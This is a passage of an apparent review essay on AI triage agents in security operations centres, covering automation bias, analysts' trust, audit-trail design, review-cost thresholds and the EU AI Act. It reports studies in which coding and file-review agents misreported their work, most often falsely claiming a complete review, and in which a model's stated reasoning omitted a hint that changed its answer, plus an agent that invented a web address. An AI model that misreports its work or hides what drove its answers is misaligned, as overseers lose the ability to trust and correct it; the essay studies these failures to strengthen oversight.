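Analysts changed 36 verdicts, making 34 less serious and two more serious. The draft verdict was uncertain in both cases that became more serious. In all seven outright conflicts, the draft's verdict was malicious and the analyst's was benign. No analyst changed a benign draft verdict, and none added an action that the Companion had not recommended.

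Banstola and colleagues consider only one of the seven conflicts a clear error by the Companion. A computer had triggered an alert by contacting a harmless service that shows users their internet address. Some password-stealing malware also contacts such services, and the alert included a link about one such program as background. The Companion reported that program as if it had been found on the computer. The other six conflicts were judgment calls. In four of them, the firewall had already blocked the suspicious traffic, so the analysts closed the tickets as benign.

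These conflicts show that the analysts read alarming drafts and were willing to reject them, but show almost nothing about how they handled reassuring ones. The analysts accepted all 38 benign drafts, which was correct if every draft was right. If some were wrong, the analysts missed the same attacks as the Companion, and the tickets would look the same. The researchers had no independent check of accuracy and suggest hiring other analysts to redo some of the tickets.

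Such a check would be worthwhile, but 38 tickets are too few for it to be conclusive. Even if other analysts confirmed every benign verdict, the true share of wrong verdicts could still be as high as 7.6% at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/38)). The result also wouldn't apply to the whole queue, because the analysts chose which tickets to give the Companion and may have picked the kinds it handled well.

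Some evidence suggests that analysts did their own checking. They added their own screenshots on 51 tickets, and on 12 they filled in details that the Companion's searches had missed. One analyst asked where a suspicious web address had come from and discovered that the Companion had invented it. Nothing in the draft distinguished the invented address from a real result. However, analysts sent the Companion follow-up messages on only 17 tickets.

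Banstola and colleagues think their observations ease the concern that analysts trust AI too much. That conclusion is too broad, because the study couldn't detect wrong benign verdicts, the errors that worry a SOC most. The conditions also encouraged caution. The SOC's managers chose the more experienced analysts partly so that they would notice mistakes, and the analysts knew they were using an experimental system at their own risk. The researchers wonder whether trust would change if management formally approved the system.

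### Deleting the uncertainty

On 26 tickets, the analyst changed the draft's uncertain verdict to benign and closed the ticket. The same rule raised 15 of these alerts. It looks for a default web address used by Cloudflare tunnels, which let people on the internet reach a computer inside a private network. Attackers use these tunnels to control infected machines, but students also use them for their own projects, which is ordinary on a university network.

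The analysts knew how common harmless tunnels were and the Companion didn't, so rejecting the uncertainty was probably sensible in most of these cases. But that frequency can't be used to tell who set up a particular tunnel, and an analyst who has closed the same harmless alert many times may also close the malicious one, as two of Kersten and colleagues' interns did with the JA3 alert.

Deleting the uncertainty also makes a mistake harder to find later. A reviewer who starts with doubtful closures, as recommended above, would skip these 26 because their final reports no longer contain any doubt. The Companion's logs preserve the original drafts, but only the researchers can see them, not the SOC's managers.

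The deletions complicate one of the standard recommendations for preventing automation bias. For *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) screened 599 articles and reviewed 48. They propose that tools disclose their confidence in each recommendation and their reliability over time, justify their recommendations, and show the options they rejected.

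These requirements are reasonable, but they come from a literature review rather than an experiment showing that they reduce errors. The Companion did disclose its uncertainty, and analysts removed it from about a quarter of all tickets. Disclosing reliability is even harder, because a supplier can't honestly state a miss rate for a SOC that has never measured one.

### How much time is left for checking?

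Saving time with AI is a benefit only if analysts still have enough time to catch mistakes. The Companion's three main users took a median of 7.6, 9.9 and 20.6 minutes from loading a ticket to closing it, including the Companion's own work and any interruptions. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the Companion saved these analysts 30–50% of their time, but this comparison relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long tickets take by hand. The slowest of the three thought that routine tickets took about 8 minutes by hand and complex ones 20 to 30, so the records don't clearly show any saving for that analyst.

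An earlier test of the Companion did time both methods. In *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, the two embedded researchers handled eight tickets twice, once by hand and once with the agent, and reversed the order for half of them. The agent reduced their total time by 36%, close to the published figure of about 40%.

The agent took 56% less time than manual investigation when the researchers had already solved the ticket by hand, but only 4% less when they used the agent first. Knowing the ticket helped whichever method came second, so the overall 36% reduction is the fairest estimate. But the researchers had built the agent themselves, and there were only eight tickets.

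None of these timings separates time spent waiting for the report from time spent reading it. An analyst who closes a ticket after eight minutes may have spent six minutes checking the evidence, or only one. One of the Companion's users said it freed time from "boring procedural tasks" for deeper analysis. If so, analysts could work faster without checking less carefully, but the recorded times can't confirm this.

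### Students solving security problems with an LLM

*LLMs in Cybersecurity* (Pekaric, Zech and Mattson, 2025) compared two focus groups of master's students with a background in cybersecurity on problems that had accepted answers. Eleven students worked unaided, and ten could use any LLM they liked. The six tasks ranged from recognising phishing emails to choosing defences against advanced attackers.

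The group with LLMs did better on the easier tasks. The largest difference was on a legitimate email, which 88% of this group judged not to be phishing, compared with 18% of the unaided group. The students with LLMs also ranked passwords more accurately and agreed more about how to respond to an incident.

The benefit was less consistent on the hardest tasks. Students had to match four defences with the threats they work best against. Those with LLMs more often made sensible matches for automated response systems and for deception technology, which plants fake targets for attackers. But they often matched redundancy (keeping spare systems) with threats it does little to stop, such as attacks on previously unknown flaws. They also struggled with a question whose correct answer was to share threat intelligence.

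Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) reports that on harder tasks the students "sometimes followed incorrect model suggestions." This is plausible, and Pekaric and colleagues interpret some of the results similarly. But their paper doesn't report what the models answered on these tasks. A student who gave a wrong answer may have followed bad advice, misunderstood good advice or not asked for any, so the results can't show how often students relied too much on the models.

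Some students chose not to use an LLM on several demanding tasks, including containing an incident and explaining a series of suspicious events. Students who used one on these tasks gave specific, technically sound answers more often. This could be under-reliance, since the others passed up help that seems to have been useful. Or stronger students may have been more willing to ask for help. Pekaric and colleagues suggest that students who didn't use the LLM may have been overconfident, short of time or unsure whether the rules allowed it.

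The study's most publicised claim concerns resilience, the ability to recover from stress. Pekaric and colleagues conclude that LLMs may amplify the performance of resilient people and help others less. They measured resilience with a six-question scale, and its correlation with accuracy was 0.86 in the LLM group and 0.49 in the unaided group.

This conclusion is weak because the groups were small. A standard test of the difference between the two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.14, so chance could easily explain the difference. The students in the LLM group also had very similar resilience scores, with a standard deviation of 0.88 points on a scale from 6 to 30. On the hard tasks, where resilience might matter most, the correlation in this group was only 0.26 and not statistically significant. A SOC shouldn't use a resilience questionnaire to decide who may work with AI.

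The researchers didn't assign the students to groups at random either, so the groups may have differed in ability from the start. The experiment is useful mainly as a sign that the same people can rely on AI too much on one task and too little on another.

A study of software developers provides more direct evidence of trust in bad security advice. In *Exploring the impact of intervention methods on developers security behavior*, Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025) gave some of 76 freelance developers an AI assistant designed to suggest an insecure way to store passwords. They still found a high level of trust in the assistant's code. Developers writing code have different habits from analysts closing alerts, but both have to judge whether a plausible answer is safe.

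### When analysts trust too little

Under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance, perhaps because it rarely causes a dramatic failure. An analyst who repeats every search a reliable agent has already run loses the time the agent was supposed to save. Ignoring the agent's warning about a real attack is as serious as accepting a wrong benign verdict.

Usage records suggest that many analysts give AI a fairly limited role. Banstola and colleagues describe a study by Singh and colleagues of 3,090 questions that 45 SOC analysts asked LLMs over ten months, or about seven per analyst per month. The analysts mainly wanted help interpreting technical data and improving their writing, and they made the decisions themselves.

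Such caution may be justified. In another study that Banstola and colleagues describe, 18 analysts worked with LLM summaries of 50 real incidents. Summaries that the model wrote alone often left out critical details or added factual errors, so analysts would be right to distrust them, but summaries that people and the model wrote together could save effort. Analysts would also be right to doubt the best of the simpler agents in ALERT-BENCH, which missed 40% of attack-related alerts.

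Surveys also suggest that trust in AI is limited. Boughton and Reid surveyed 58 cybersecurity professionals about AI at work for *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in SOC Operations*. Only 19% highly trusted its recommendations, and 34% trusted them partially. One respondent wrote, "I trust it for correlation, not for action." The researchers recruited mainly through LinkedIn. They were interested in machine learning rather than LLMs, but let respondents decide what counted as AI. The 19% is about 11 people, so it is a poor guide to the profession.

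The same respondents were much more positive about filtering. 84% said AI had reduced irrelevant alerts, and one estimated that it removed 80% of "the junk". This is hard to reconcile with low trust, because people who let AI remove most of their alerts are relying on it heavily, even if they doubt its recommendations. They may notice their doubts when they see a recommendation but forget about the filter because they never see the alerts it suppressed.

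False alarms are the usual explanation for distrust. The experiment by Dixon and colleagues supports this explanation, but the evidence from SOCs is mostly opinion. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) is a qualitative study of analysts' views of alarms, so the number in its title shouldn't be treated as a measured rate.

Splunk's *Busywork Is Breaking the SOC* reports that 55% of survey respondents have too many false positives, which Splunk says often lead analysts to second-guess or ignore alerts. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* describes a Vectra survey in which hundreds of professionals complained that false alarms lead to burnout and missed threats. Splunk and Vectra both sell products they say improve threat detection. The respondents may well be right, but neither survey counted how many true alerts analysts ignored.

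The complaints could also encourage suppliers to reduce false alarms even if their tools then miss more attacks. Tilbury and Flowerday's requirements include that suppliers compete on low false-positive rates, although they stress that a SOC can't tolerate misses. As in the monthly example above, analysts may welcome a drop in false alarms without noticing that misses have doubled. Distrust caused by false alarms can therefore lead a SOC to choose a tool that its analysts trust more but that misses more attacks.

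In an experiment with 139 people who had cybersecurity knowledge, explaining an AI's decisions about blocking malicious websites didn't increase trust in the AI. Participants trusted it less after using it, and they had their own criteria for what made a website malicious. Lower trust might be an improvement if the AI was often wrong, so this result alone doesn't show that participants relied on it too little.

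### Are analysts losing their skills?

Bainbridge's warning about lost skills applies to SOCs, but the available surveys mostly cover training and changing roles. In Boughton and Reid's survey, 57% of respondents had received no formal training in AI, and one said they had "access to powerful tools, but no idea how they work." This is a lack of new skills rather than the loss of existing ones that Bainbridge warned about.

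Several respondents thought their work had become more skilled because they spent less time on routine tickets and more on hunting for threats or analysing complex behaviour. That may be true of people who had already learned the routine work. Most respondents had more than five years of experience, so their answers can't show how well a beginner would learn if AI handled those tickets from the start.

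The university SOC would have been a good place to study whether analysts lose skill, because it trains students as well as protecting the network. Toward the end of the study, the analyst who used the Companion most said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." When the system was offline for maintenance, the three main users asked when it would be back. These comments show that the analysts depended on a convenient tool, but not that they had become less able to work without it. To measure lost skill, the researchers would have had to test the analysts on comparable tickets without the Companion, before they started using it and again some months later.

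AI can also help people learn. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) examined how people without security expertise worked with an LLM on tasks such as detecting phishing emails, including when they revised their decisions or resisted its suggestions. They improved when they went from working with the LLM to working alone. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, and experts could still lose skills over several years even if novices gain them in a short study.

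### What analysts say and what they do

Analysts' stated preferences can be a poor guide to how they will use AI. *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers* (Tilbury and Flowerday, 2025) surveyed 720 analysts about two stages of incident response. The analysts preferred entirely human or fully automated processes to anything in between. The Companion falls in between, since it gathers evidence and drafts a verdict that a person can change, yet its users voluntarily put almost half of their SOC's tickets through it.

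The two results don't necessarily conflict. The students in one university SOC may differ from the 720 analysts, and people can dislike an arrangement in general but enjoy a good example of it. For *Navigating Autonomy*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues interviewed 27 security experts, who assigned tasks to AI, people or both according to the skills they thought each had. Most were senior managers, so their answers show how they would divide the work but not what happens when an analyst has 40 alerts waiting.

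The claims that analysts distrust AI, resent false alarms and want full control or full automation therefore rest on opinion. The claims that they reuse drafts, delete uncertainty and lower the severity of verdicts rest on recorded behaviour, although from only six people. The claim that they accept AI verdicts that wrongly label threats benign is mostly an inference from pilots, doctors and students. The inference is strong because the same pattern has appeared in so many settings, but none of these studies measured it among analysts in a working SOC.

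A SOC could measure over-reliance by giving analysts a set of tickets from known attacks, each with an AI draft that wrongly calls the activity benign. Other analysts would get the same tickets without drafts, to show how many attacks people catch on their own. The set would also need correct drafts, both benign and malicious, or the analysts would soon learn to reject every draft. Even a small test could be informative. If analysts accepted all 20 wrong drafts in a test, the SOC could be 95% confident that their over-reliance rate on such tickets was at least 86%.

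## Why do actions without traceable evidence lose trust?

Analysts' trust in a triage tool should roughly match the tool's abilities. Lee and See call this calibrated trust in their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. They define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust that exceeds the system's abilities (overtrust) can lead to over-reliance, and trust that falls short of them (distrust) can lead to under-reliance.

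Lee and See use "resolution" for how closely trust follows differences in tools' ability. If an analyst trusts a tool that misses 40% of attacks almost as much as a tool that misses 3%, that trust has poor resolution. They use "specificity" for how much trust depends on the particular function or moment. An analyst with specific trust might accept a tool's verdicts on malware but check its verdicts on foreign logins.

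A general readiness to trust machines doesn't seem to be the main problem. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See describe, people who scored high on a questionnaire measuring this trait detected 53.4% of the failures of steady automation, while low scorers detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do, but say this needs more research.

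People need information to adjust their trust in automation. Lee and See divide this information into performance (what the automation has done), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Trust based on only one of these is fragile. An analyst who sees only outcomes knows only about performance, and in triage even that knowledge is incomplete because she sees false alarms but not most misses.

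An analyst learns little about a tool's reliability from a month in which no missed attack comes to light. Suppose a SOC receives 100 attack-related alerts a month and has either a good tool that misses 3 of them or a bad one that misses 20. Each miss has a 2% chance of coming to light, for example through a customer's complaint. The chance that none does in a month is 0.98³, or 94%, with the good tool and 0.98²⁰, or 67%, with the bad one. If the analyst initially considered the two tools equally likely, one such month would make her only about 59% sure that she had the good one. Six such months would raise this to 89%, but by then the bad tool would have missed 120 attack-related alerts.

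### What a visible error does to trust

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students looked at slides of terrain and decided whether each contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Knowing the reason increased their trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

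Being given a reason for an error helps a person treat it as a limited problem, which is sensible if the reason is correct and the problem is limited. But the explanation also raised the students' trust when it shouldn't have, so it didn't necessarily make their trust in the aid better calibrated. Suppose a supplier tells a SOC that its agent closed an attack-related alert because one log arrived late. The analysts may go back to trusting the agent on everything, although they still don't know how many other alerts it closed for the same reason. They could find out only from records of those closures.

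People may trust actions without traceable evidence for months while nothing visibly goes wrong. After one serious error, they may stop trusting all such actions, because they can't tell which others the same fault affected.

### Explanation, evidence and action log

Suppose an LLM agent closes the alert about the Leeds accountant's login and writes, "She is travelling in Brazil, and there was no suspicious activity in her mailbox." This is an explanation, the reasons a system or person gives for an action. Evidence is the records the agent retrieved, in this case a calendar entry for a trip to Brazil. An action log lists what the agent did, and this one shows that the agent read the calendar, searched one hour of the mailbox log, received no records and closed the alert.

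The explanation is quick to read and suggests what to check, but it may be false. The calendar entry is genuine, but it can't show who logged in. From the action log, the analyst can learn something that the explanation and the calendar could not show, which is that the claim about the mailbox depends on an empty search. The screenshots that persuaded the university analysts to use the Companion were this kind of evidence and had similar limits.

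The software that runs the model normally logs each tool call as it happens, whereas the model itself writes the explanation. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the final reports of coding agents, LLM agents that write and edit software, with the logs from 5,851 sessions with real developers. The reports referred to only about one action in eleven. A language model that tried to reconstruct each log from the report alone recovered roughly a fifth of it.

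The reports are better than these numbers suggest. The researchers matched each claim in a report to at most one action, so a true statement such as "I read all the configuration files" would account for only one of them. The published counts imply averages of about four claims per report and 65 tool calls per session, so most actions had to go unmatched. A report that listed all 65 would also be tedious to read. The figures still show that a reader can't rely on the report instead of the log. Sessions that later needed human correction had no larger gaps than others.

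The reports also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely when the agent had departed from it. This is a more serious problem than brevity because a reader could believe that the agent had carried out planned checks that it skipped.

### Reports of checks that never happened

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents report work they didn't do. They gave 12 models five file-review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service, and asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review. All the files fitted within the models' limits on text length. The researchers counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it had reached the model.

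| What happened | Runs | Share of 1,140 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent covered every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| It left files out, and the report disclosed this | 152 | 13.3% |
| It left files out, and the report didn't mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| It left files out, and the report claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 622 (80.4%) were misleading, though in different ways depending on the model. Claude Opus 5's reports falsely claimed a complete review in 36 of its 61 incomplete runs and disclosed the gap in the other 25. Grok-4.6's reports made that false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but didn't mention the gap in another 54.

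The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely reported a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had covered every file. The extra misses came from skipping files rather than from the false claim itself, but the claim gave the reader no reason to check the skipped files.

Triaging an alert usually takes far fewer searches than reviewing a folder, so the 80% figure can't be used to estimate how often triage reports mislead. A SOC could apply the same test to its own agent by comparing every "I checked" in a report with the log.

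A subtler error is to report too broad a conclusion from a real action. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) identifies this as the main problem in its cases. In the Leeds example, the agent did search the mailbox log, but only for one hour.

### Does a model's stated reasoning reflect what drove its answer?

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and it is tempting to treat this text as a record of how they decided. Researchers test it by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a supposed expert's opinion. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the written reasoning acknowledges it:

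faithfulness = answers where the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ answers that the hint changed

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) applied this test to 12 openly available models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hints. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. Earlier research had found 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The rates depend heavily on who or what judges the text. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

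A keyword count found that about 87.5% of the reasoning texts acknowledged the hint, compared with 28.6% of the final answers. This gap may simply reflect length, since a short answer leaves out most things, but Young takes it as a sign that models suppress the acknowledgment. Either way, an analyst who sees only the final summary is unlikely to learn that an old comment on the ticket changed the verdict.

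*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) disputes what the hint test measures. It argues that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint, and points out that a model may mention a hint when checking its answer even if the hint had no influence. These are good reasons not to treat the percentages as a general measure of honesty. Leaving out the hint still matters in triage, because a reviewer who doesn't know about it can't ask whether it was reliable.

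A reviewer can check whether the retrieved records justify closing the alert. The answer doesn't depend on what caused the model to close it, so she doesn't need to determine what happened inside the model.

Explanations can make people check less. Students in Dzindolet's study relied more on an unreliable aid once they knew why it might fail. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe three user studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, in which people found basic action logs cumbersome to check. An interface designed to help them find errors raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

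The earlier rule that a check is worthwhile when p × d × L > c suggests when an explanation should help. A fluent paragraph about travel may lower the analyst's estimate of p, the chance that the closure is wrong, without reducing c, the effort of checking. She will then accept more verdicts, including wrong ones. A link that opens the mailbox search with its time range highlighted reduces c, so more checks become worth her time.

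### Can human analysts explain their decisions?

*Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) tested whether analysts can say why they closed an alert. People who distrust automated triage sometimes argue that a human analyst can at least do this. In the study, 12 full-time analysts at a European SOC judged six cases from the SOC's past alerts, using their normal tools but no AI. They had 30 minutes to decide whether each was a true or false alarm and to write down why.

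| Case | Type of alarm | Right verdicts (of 12) | Right explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled vulnerability scan | False | 12 | 8 |
| Developers' network traffic | False | 11 | 1 |
| Contact with a malware controller | True | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity check | False | 9 | 2 |
| Wi-Fi retransmissions | False | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious PowerShell script | True | 10 | 4 |

The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%). They explained 57 of those 60, but only 22 of the explanations (39%) identified the actual cause. The individual cases add up to 23 (40%).

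In the clearest case, eleven analysts correctly called traffic from developers' computers harmless, but only one could say why. Some confirmed that it had simply felt normal. For the true alarms, several analysts just repeated the alert's name or the security tool's verdict. They could have given the same explanation for a false alarm, so it gives a reviewer nothing to check.

Neither experience nor confidence predicted good explanations. The best performers compared several log fields and looked up devices in the SOC's asset database. Many analysts complained of missing information, although nearly everything they wanted was in the logs or that database. They apparently had trouble finding it in time.

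The 83% is also less impressive than it sounds, because four of the six cases were false alarms. An analyst who called every alert false without reading it would have scored 67%. The correct answer to one case is unclear. Moosmann and colleagues classify the Windows connectivity check as a false alarm, but in a footnote they call it a true one because the machine should never have produced such traffic. If the footnote is right, the analysts' accuracy falls to 75%.

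The researchers judged the explanations strictly, and analysts had only about five minutes per case. Moosmann and colleagues acknowledge that some analysts may have known the cause but expressed it poorly. The study covered one SOC and didn't test any agents on the same cases, so it can't show whether software explains alerts better than people do.

Its 39% also measures something different from Young's faithfulness rates. Moosmann and colleagues checked whether an explanation was correct about the alert, while Young checked whether the reasoning disclosed what had influenced the answer. An analyst who writes "it looked normal" may be faithfully reporting her real reason, even if it is wrong about the alert.

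The result still undermines the claim that human decisions are traceable by default. Being able to question an analyst and hold her responsible is valuable, but it doesn't give a reviewer the evidence behind a closure from three months ago. The SOC must store what the analyst searched for and found, just as it must for an agent. A SIEM can record her searches automatically, so she doesn't have to reconstruct them from memory.

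### A sufficient record for one closed alert

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical decisions with the people who own and approve them. That definition covers a model's whole life, from training onward. A SOC needs a smaller, more exact record for a single closed alert, and the table shows one for the Leeds login. The time zone matters here because British summer time is one hour ahead of UTC, the standard time that many logs use.

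| Field | What to store | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The original alert and any messages from users | Login from Brazil on 9 June at 02:00 UTC (3 a.m. in Leeds) |
| Searches | Every query, its source, its time range and whether it succeeded, failed or came back empty | Calendar, 1–14 June: one record. Mailbox log, 9 June, 03:00–04:00 UTC: empty |
| Results | Copies of the retrieved records, and a list of anything the model didn't receive | Calendar entry "São Paulo, 8–12 June"; nothing left out |
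| Versions | The dated model, its instructions and the detection rules | Model of 2 March; instructions of 20 January; login rule 14 |
| Decision | The verdict, the evidence for each claim and any checks not yet done | Harmless. Travel: calendar entry. Mailbox: no records found. Device: not checked |
| Action | What changed and when | Alert closed at 04:31 UTC; login session left open |
| Approver | The person who approved the action, or the policy that allowed it and that policy's owner | No individual approval; travel policy, owned by the SOC manager |
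| Undo | How to reverse the action, and what can't be reversed | Reopen the alert, end the session and reset the password; forwarded mail can't be recalled |

The record needs copies of the evidence because logs expire. It also needs a list of what the model didn't receive, because software often shortens long results before passing them on. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs LLM agents, records whether each item reached the model and, if not, the reason, such as a lack of permission or a length limit. Without this information, a reviewer might assume that the model had processed a log line it never received.

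A triage record should list unfinished checks separately because agents may act without decisive evidence. In controlled tests, *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found that agents sometimes continued when the researchers withheld that evidence, and that a conflicting claim from the person making the request affected them more than missing evidence did. The record should therefore also keep a user's message separate from independent evidence. An intruder who controls the accountant's mailbox could reply, "Yes, that was me."

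A reviewer can find the wrong closure in a few steps:

1. She starts with the decision and sees that the claim about the mailbox rests on an empty search.
2. She compares that search with the alert. The login happened at 02:00 UTC, but the search began at 03:00. The agent apparently treated Leeds time as UTC.
3. She repeats the search for 02:00–03:00 UTC and finds a rule, created at 02:04, that forwards invoices to an outside address.
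4. She reopens the alert and follows the undo instructions, then asks the accountant about the login by phone rather than by email.
5. She searches the other records for closures where the time range didn't include the alert.

The last step is possible only because the time ranges are in a separate field. If they appeared only in an explanation, someone would have to read every closure. The versions also help to narrow the search. The faulty instructions date from January, but British time equals UTC in winter. They therefore did no harm until the clocks changed in late March, and a test in February would have found nothing wrong.

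The record also keeps the loss of trust specific, in Lee and See's sense. The SOC can reopen the affected closures and stop relying on the agent for similar alerts until someone fixes the instructions. This error gives the SOC no reason to distrust closures whose searches covered the right hours.

A complete record doesn't prove that a decision was right. *Agent libOS* notes that its own records can contain every required link even when the action was unsafe or the reasoning was wrong. If the mailbox log had stopped reaching the SIEM, even the corrected search would have returned nothing.

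Somebody could also alter the record. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, found no mention of protection against tampering in the descriptions of the tracing systems it compares, so their traces are only as trustworthy as whoever holds them. AIDA's components can add to their shared record but not rewrite it. This keeps the agent from changing earlier entries, but an intruder with an administrator's password might still be able to.

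A common safeguard is to give each entry a fingerprint that depends on the one before it:

hₙ = H(entryₙ, hₙ₋₁)

H is a function that turns any text into a short code, or fingerprint, and changing even one character of the text almost certainly changes the fingerprint. If an intruder alters entry 50, the fingerprints from 50 onward no longer match. The SOC has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint somewhere the intruder can't reach, because otherwise the intruder could recalculate them all.

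### What security leaders say they need

Strike48, which sells a platform for security agents, surveyed 534 security and IT leaders in Britain, Canada and the United States in the second half of 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, 53% said trusted autonomy requires a full audit trail of every action and the data behind it. More respondents (57%) wanted proven accuracy in their own environment over time, and 40% wanted a reliable way to undo any action.

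These preferences are related, because a SOC can't prove an agent's accuracy without checking individual decisions. But 47% didn't name an audit trail, so the survey hardly shows a consensus. It also doesn't show that audit trails would make leaders' trust more accurate, since a SOC might be reassured by a full trail even if nobody reads it.

Only 30% said they let agents act with high or full autonomy, while 47% have people carry out or approve actions and 23% let agents act within defined limits. The survey also reports that the share using agents in their SOC rose from 36% in May to 74%. That is a large increase for a few months, and differences between samples may explain part of it. Strike48's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), published in May, surveyed only 100 leaders. Of these, 84% thought agents should do first-tier work, but just 22% were ready to automate it. Strike48 benefits if buyers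 see this gap as a problem that a better product can solve.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these records for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The article sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Elsewhere, the Act requires suppliers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

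Article 14 requires designs that let people oversee the system effectively. Overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Skitka's training experiment suggests that awareness alone is a weak protection.

Most SOC tools probably fall outside both articles. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply and critical digital infrastructure, but its introductory recitals exclude components meant solely for cybersecurity. A tool with a second purpose might still be high-risk. For example, software that looks for disloyal employees as well as intruders could fall under the list's entry for AI that monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour. A company would need legal advice on such a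 case.

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. For now, most SOCs that keep a full evidence trail for their closed alerts will be doing so because they need it themselves, or because a customer or another law requires it.

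## Which decisions should be automated, and which checks work?

A SOC can sensibly close an alert without review when a review would cost more than it is likely to save. Let p be the probability that the alert belongs to an attack, M the loss from missing it and r the cost of a review. Closing the alert unreviewed costs pM on average, and a reviewer who catches every attack removes that cost for the price of r. The SOC should therefore close the alert if:

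pM < r

If a review costs $20 and a miss costs $200,000, the threshold for p is 20 ÷ 200,000, or 1 in 10,000.

Real reviewers don't catch everything. If they catch a share c of the attacks they review, a review saves only cpM, and the SOC should close the alert if:

p < r ÷ (cM)

At c = 0.5, the threshold is 1 in 5,000. This is the earlier rule for checking closed alerts, with money in place of analysts' hours. If an alert has a 1 in 8,000 chance of belonging to an attack, a careful review saves up to $25 on average, which justifies its $20 cost, but a complacent one that catches half the attacks saves only $12.50. Complacency makes the review cost more than it saves, but it doesn't make the alert any safer to close, so it is a reason to improve reviews before abandoning them.

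Applying the rule to an average can be misleading. In the earlier monthly example, 20 of 89,930 closed alerts were misses, or about 1 in 4,500. At c = 0.5, reviewing all of them would cost $1.8 million and save $2 million, so it seems just worthwhile. But 15 of the misses were among 2,000 doubtful closures. Reviewing only those would cost $40,000 and save $1.5 million, while reviewing the rest would cost nearly $1.8 million and save $500,000. The SOC should review the doubtful closures and only a small random sample of the others, to test its estimate of p.

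The rule fails if p is poorly calibrated. When p is well calibrated, about 1% of the alerts with a p of 1% belong to attacks. Suppose a classifier assigns a p of 1 in 100,000 to foreign logins that the user approved by phone, but the true figure is 1 in 20. If the SOC closes 400 of these alerts a month, it saves $8,000 in reviews and misses 20 attack-related alerts, with an expected loss of $4 million. The SOC won't find the mistake in its own records if it marks every closed alert as harmless.

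### How a wrong verdict affects reviewers

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) measured something close to c. Bono had 167 professional security analysts each judge 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported as suspicious. One group worked unaided, and another saw the verdicts and reasons of Microsoft's triage agent. A third received the emails in the agent's order without knowing that the agent had set it. The agent had judged all 93 original emails correctly, so Bono planted wrong verdicts with plausible reasons.

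| Agent's verdict | Right answers from analysts who saw it | Right answers from unaided analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 46% | 52% |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | 54% | 83% |

Analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict caught 54% of the attacks, while unaided analysts caught 83% of the same kind. With the costs above, this lower catch rate moves the threshold from about 1 in 8,300 to 1 in 5,400. Wrong alarms had no clear effect. The experiment provides direct evidence on reassuring verdicts, which the university SOC study lacked, but it was run online and partly paid people for speed.

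Microsoft's product closes emails that the agent considers harmless, and Bono argues that this is the right policy because analysts mostly agree with the agent. His figures don't fully support that. Suppose the agent misses 20% of attacks, as in the experiment. If analysts review only the emails it flags, they catch 70% of attacks (0.8 × 0.88). If they also review the rest, they catch another 11% (0.2 × 0.54), and the miss rate falls from 30% to 19%.

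Whether it is worth the money is another question. One in 20 of the emails that the agent called harmless was an attack. If a review costs $1 and each resulting false alarm costs $20, reviewing these emails pays when a missed attack costs more than about $136 on average:

(1 + 0.95 × 0.14 × 20) ÷ (0.05 × 0.54) ≈ 136

In Bono's best-known result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many attacks per minute. Most of that gain comes from not reviewing what the agent closed, and the figure assumes the agent makes no mistakes. Under his pessimistic assumptions, analysts found 3.1 times as many, which is still a large gain. Microsoft sells the agent, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

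### Disabling accounts and isolating computers

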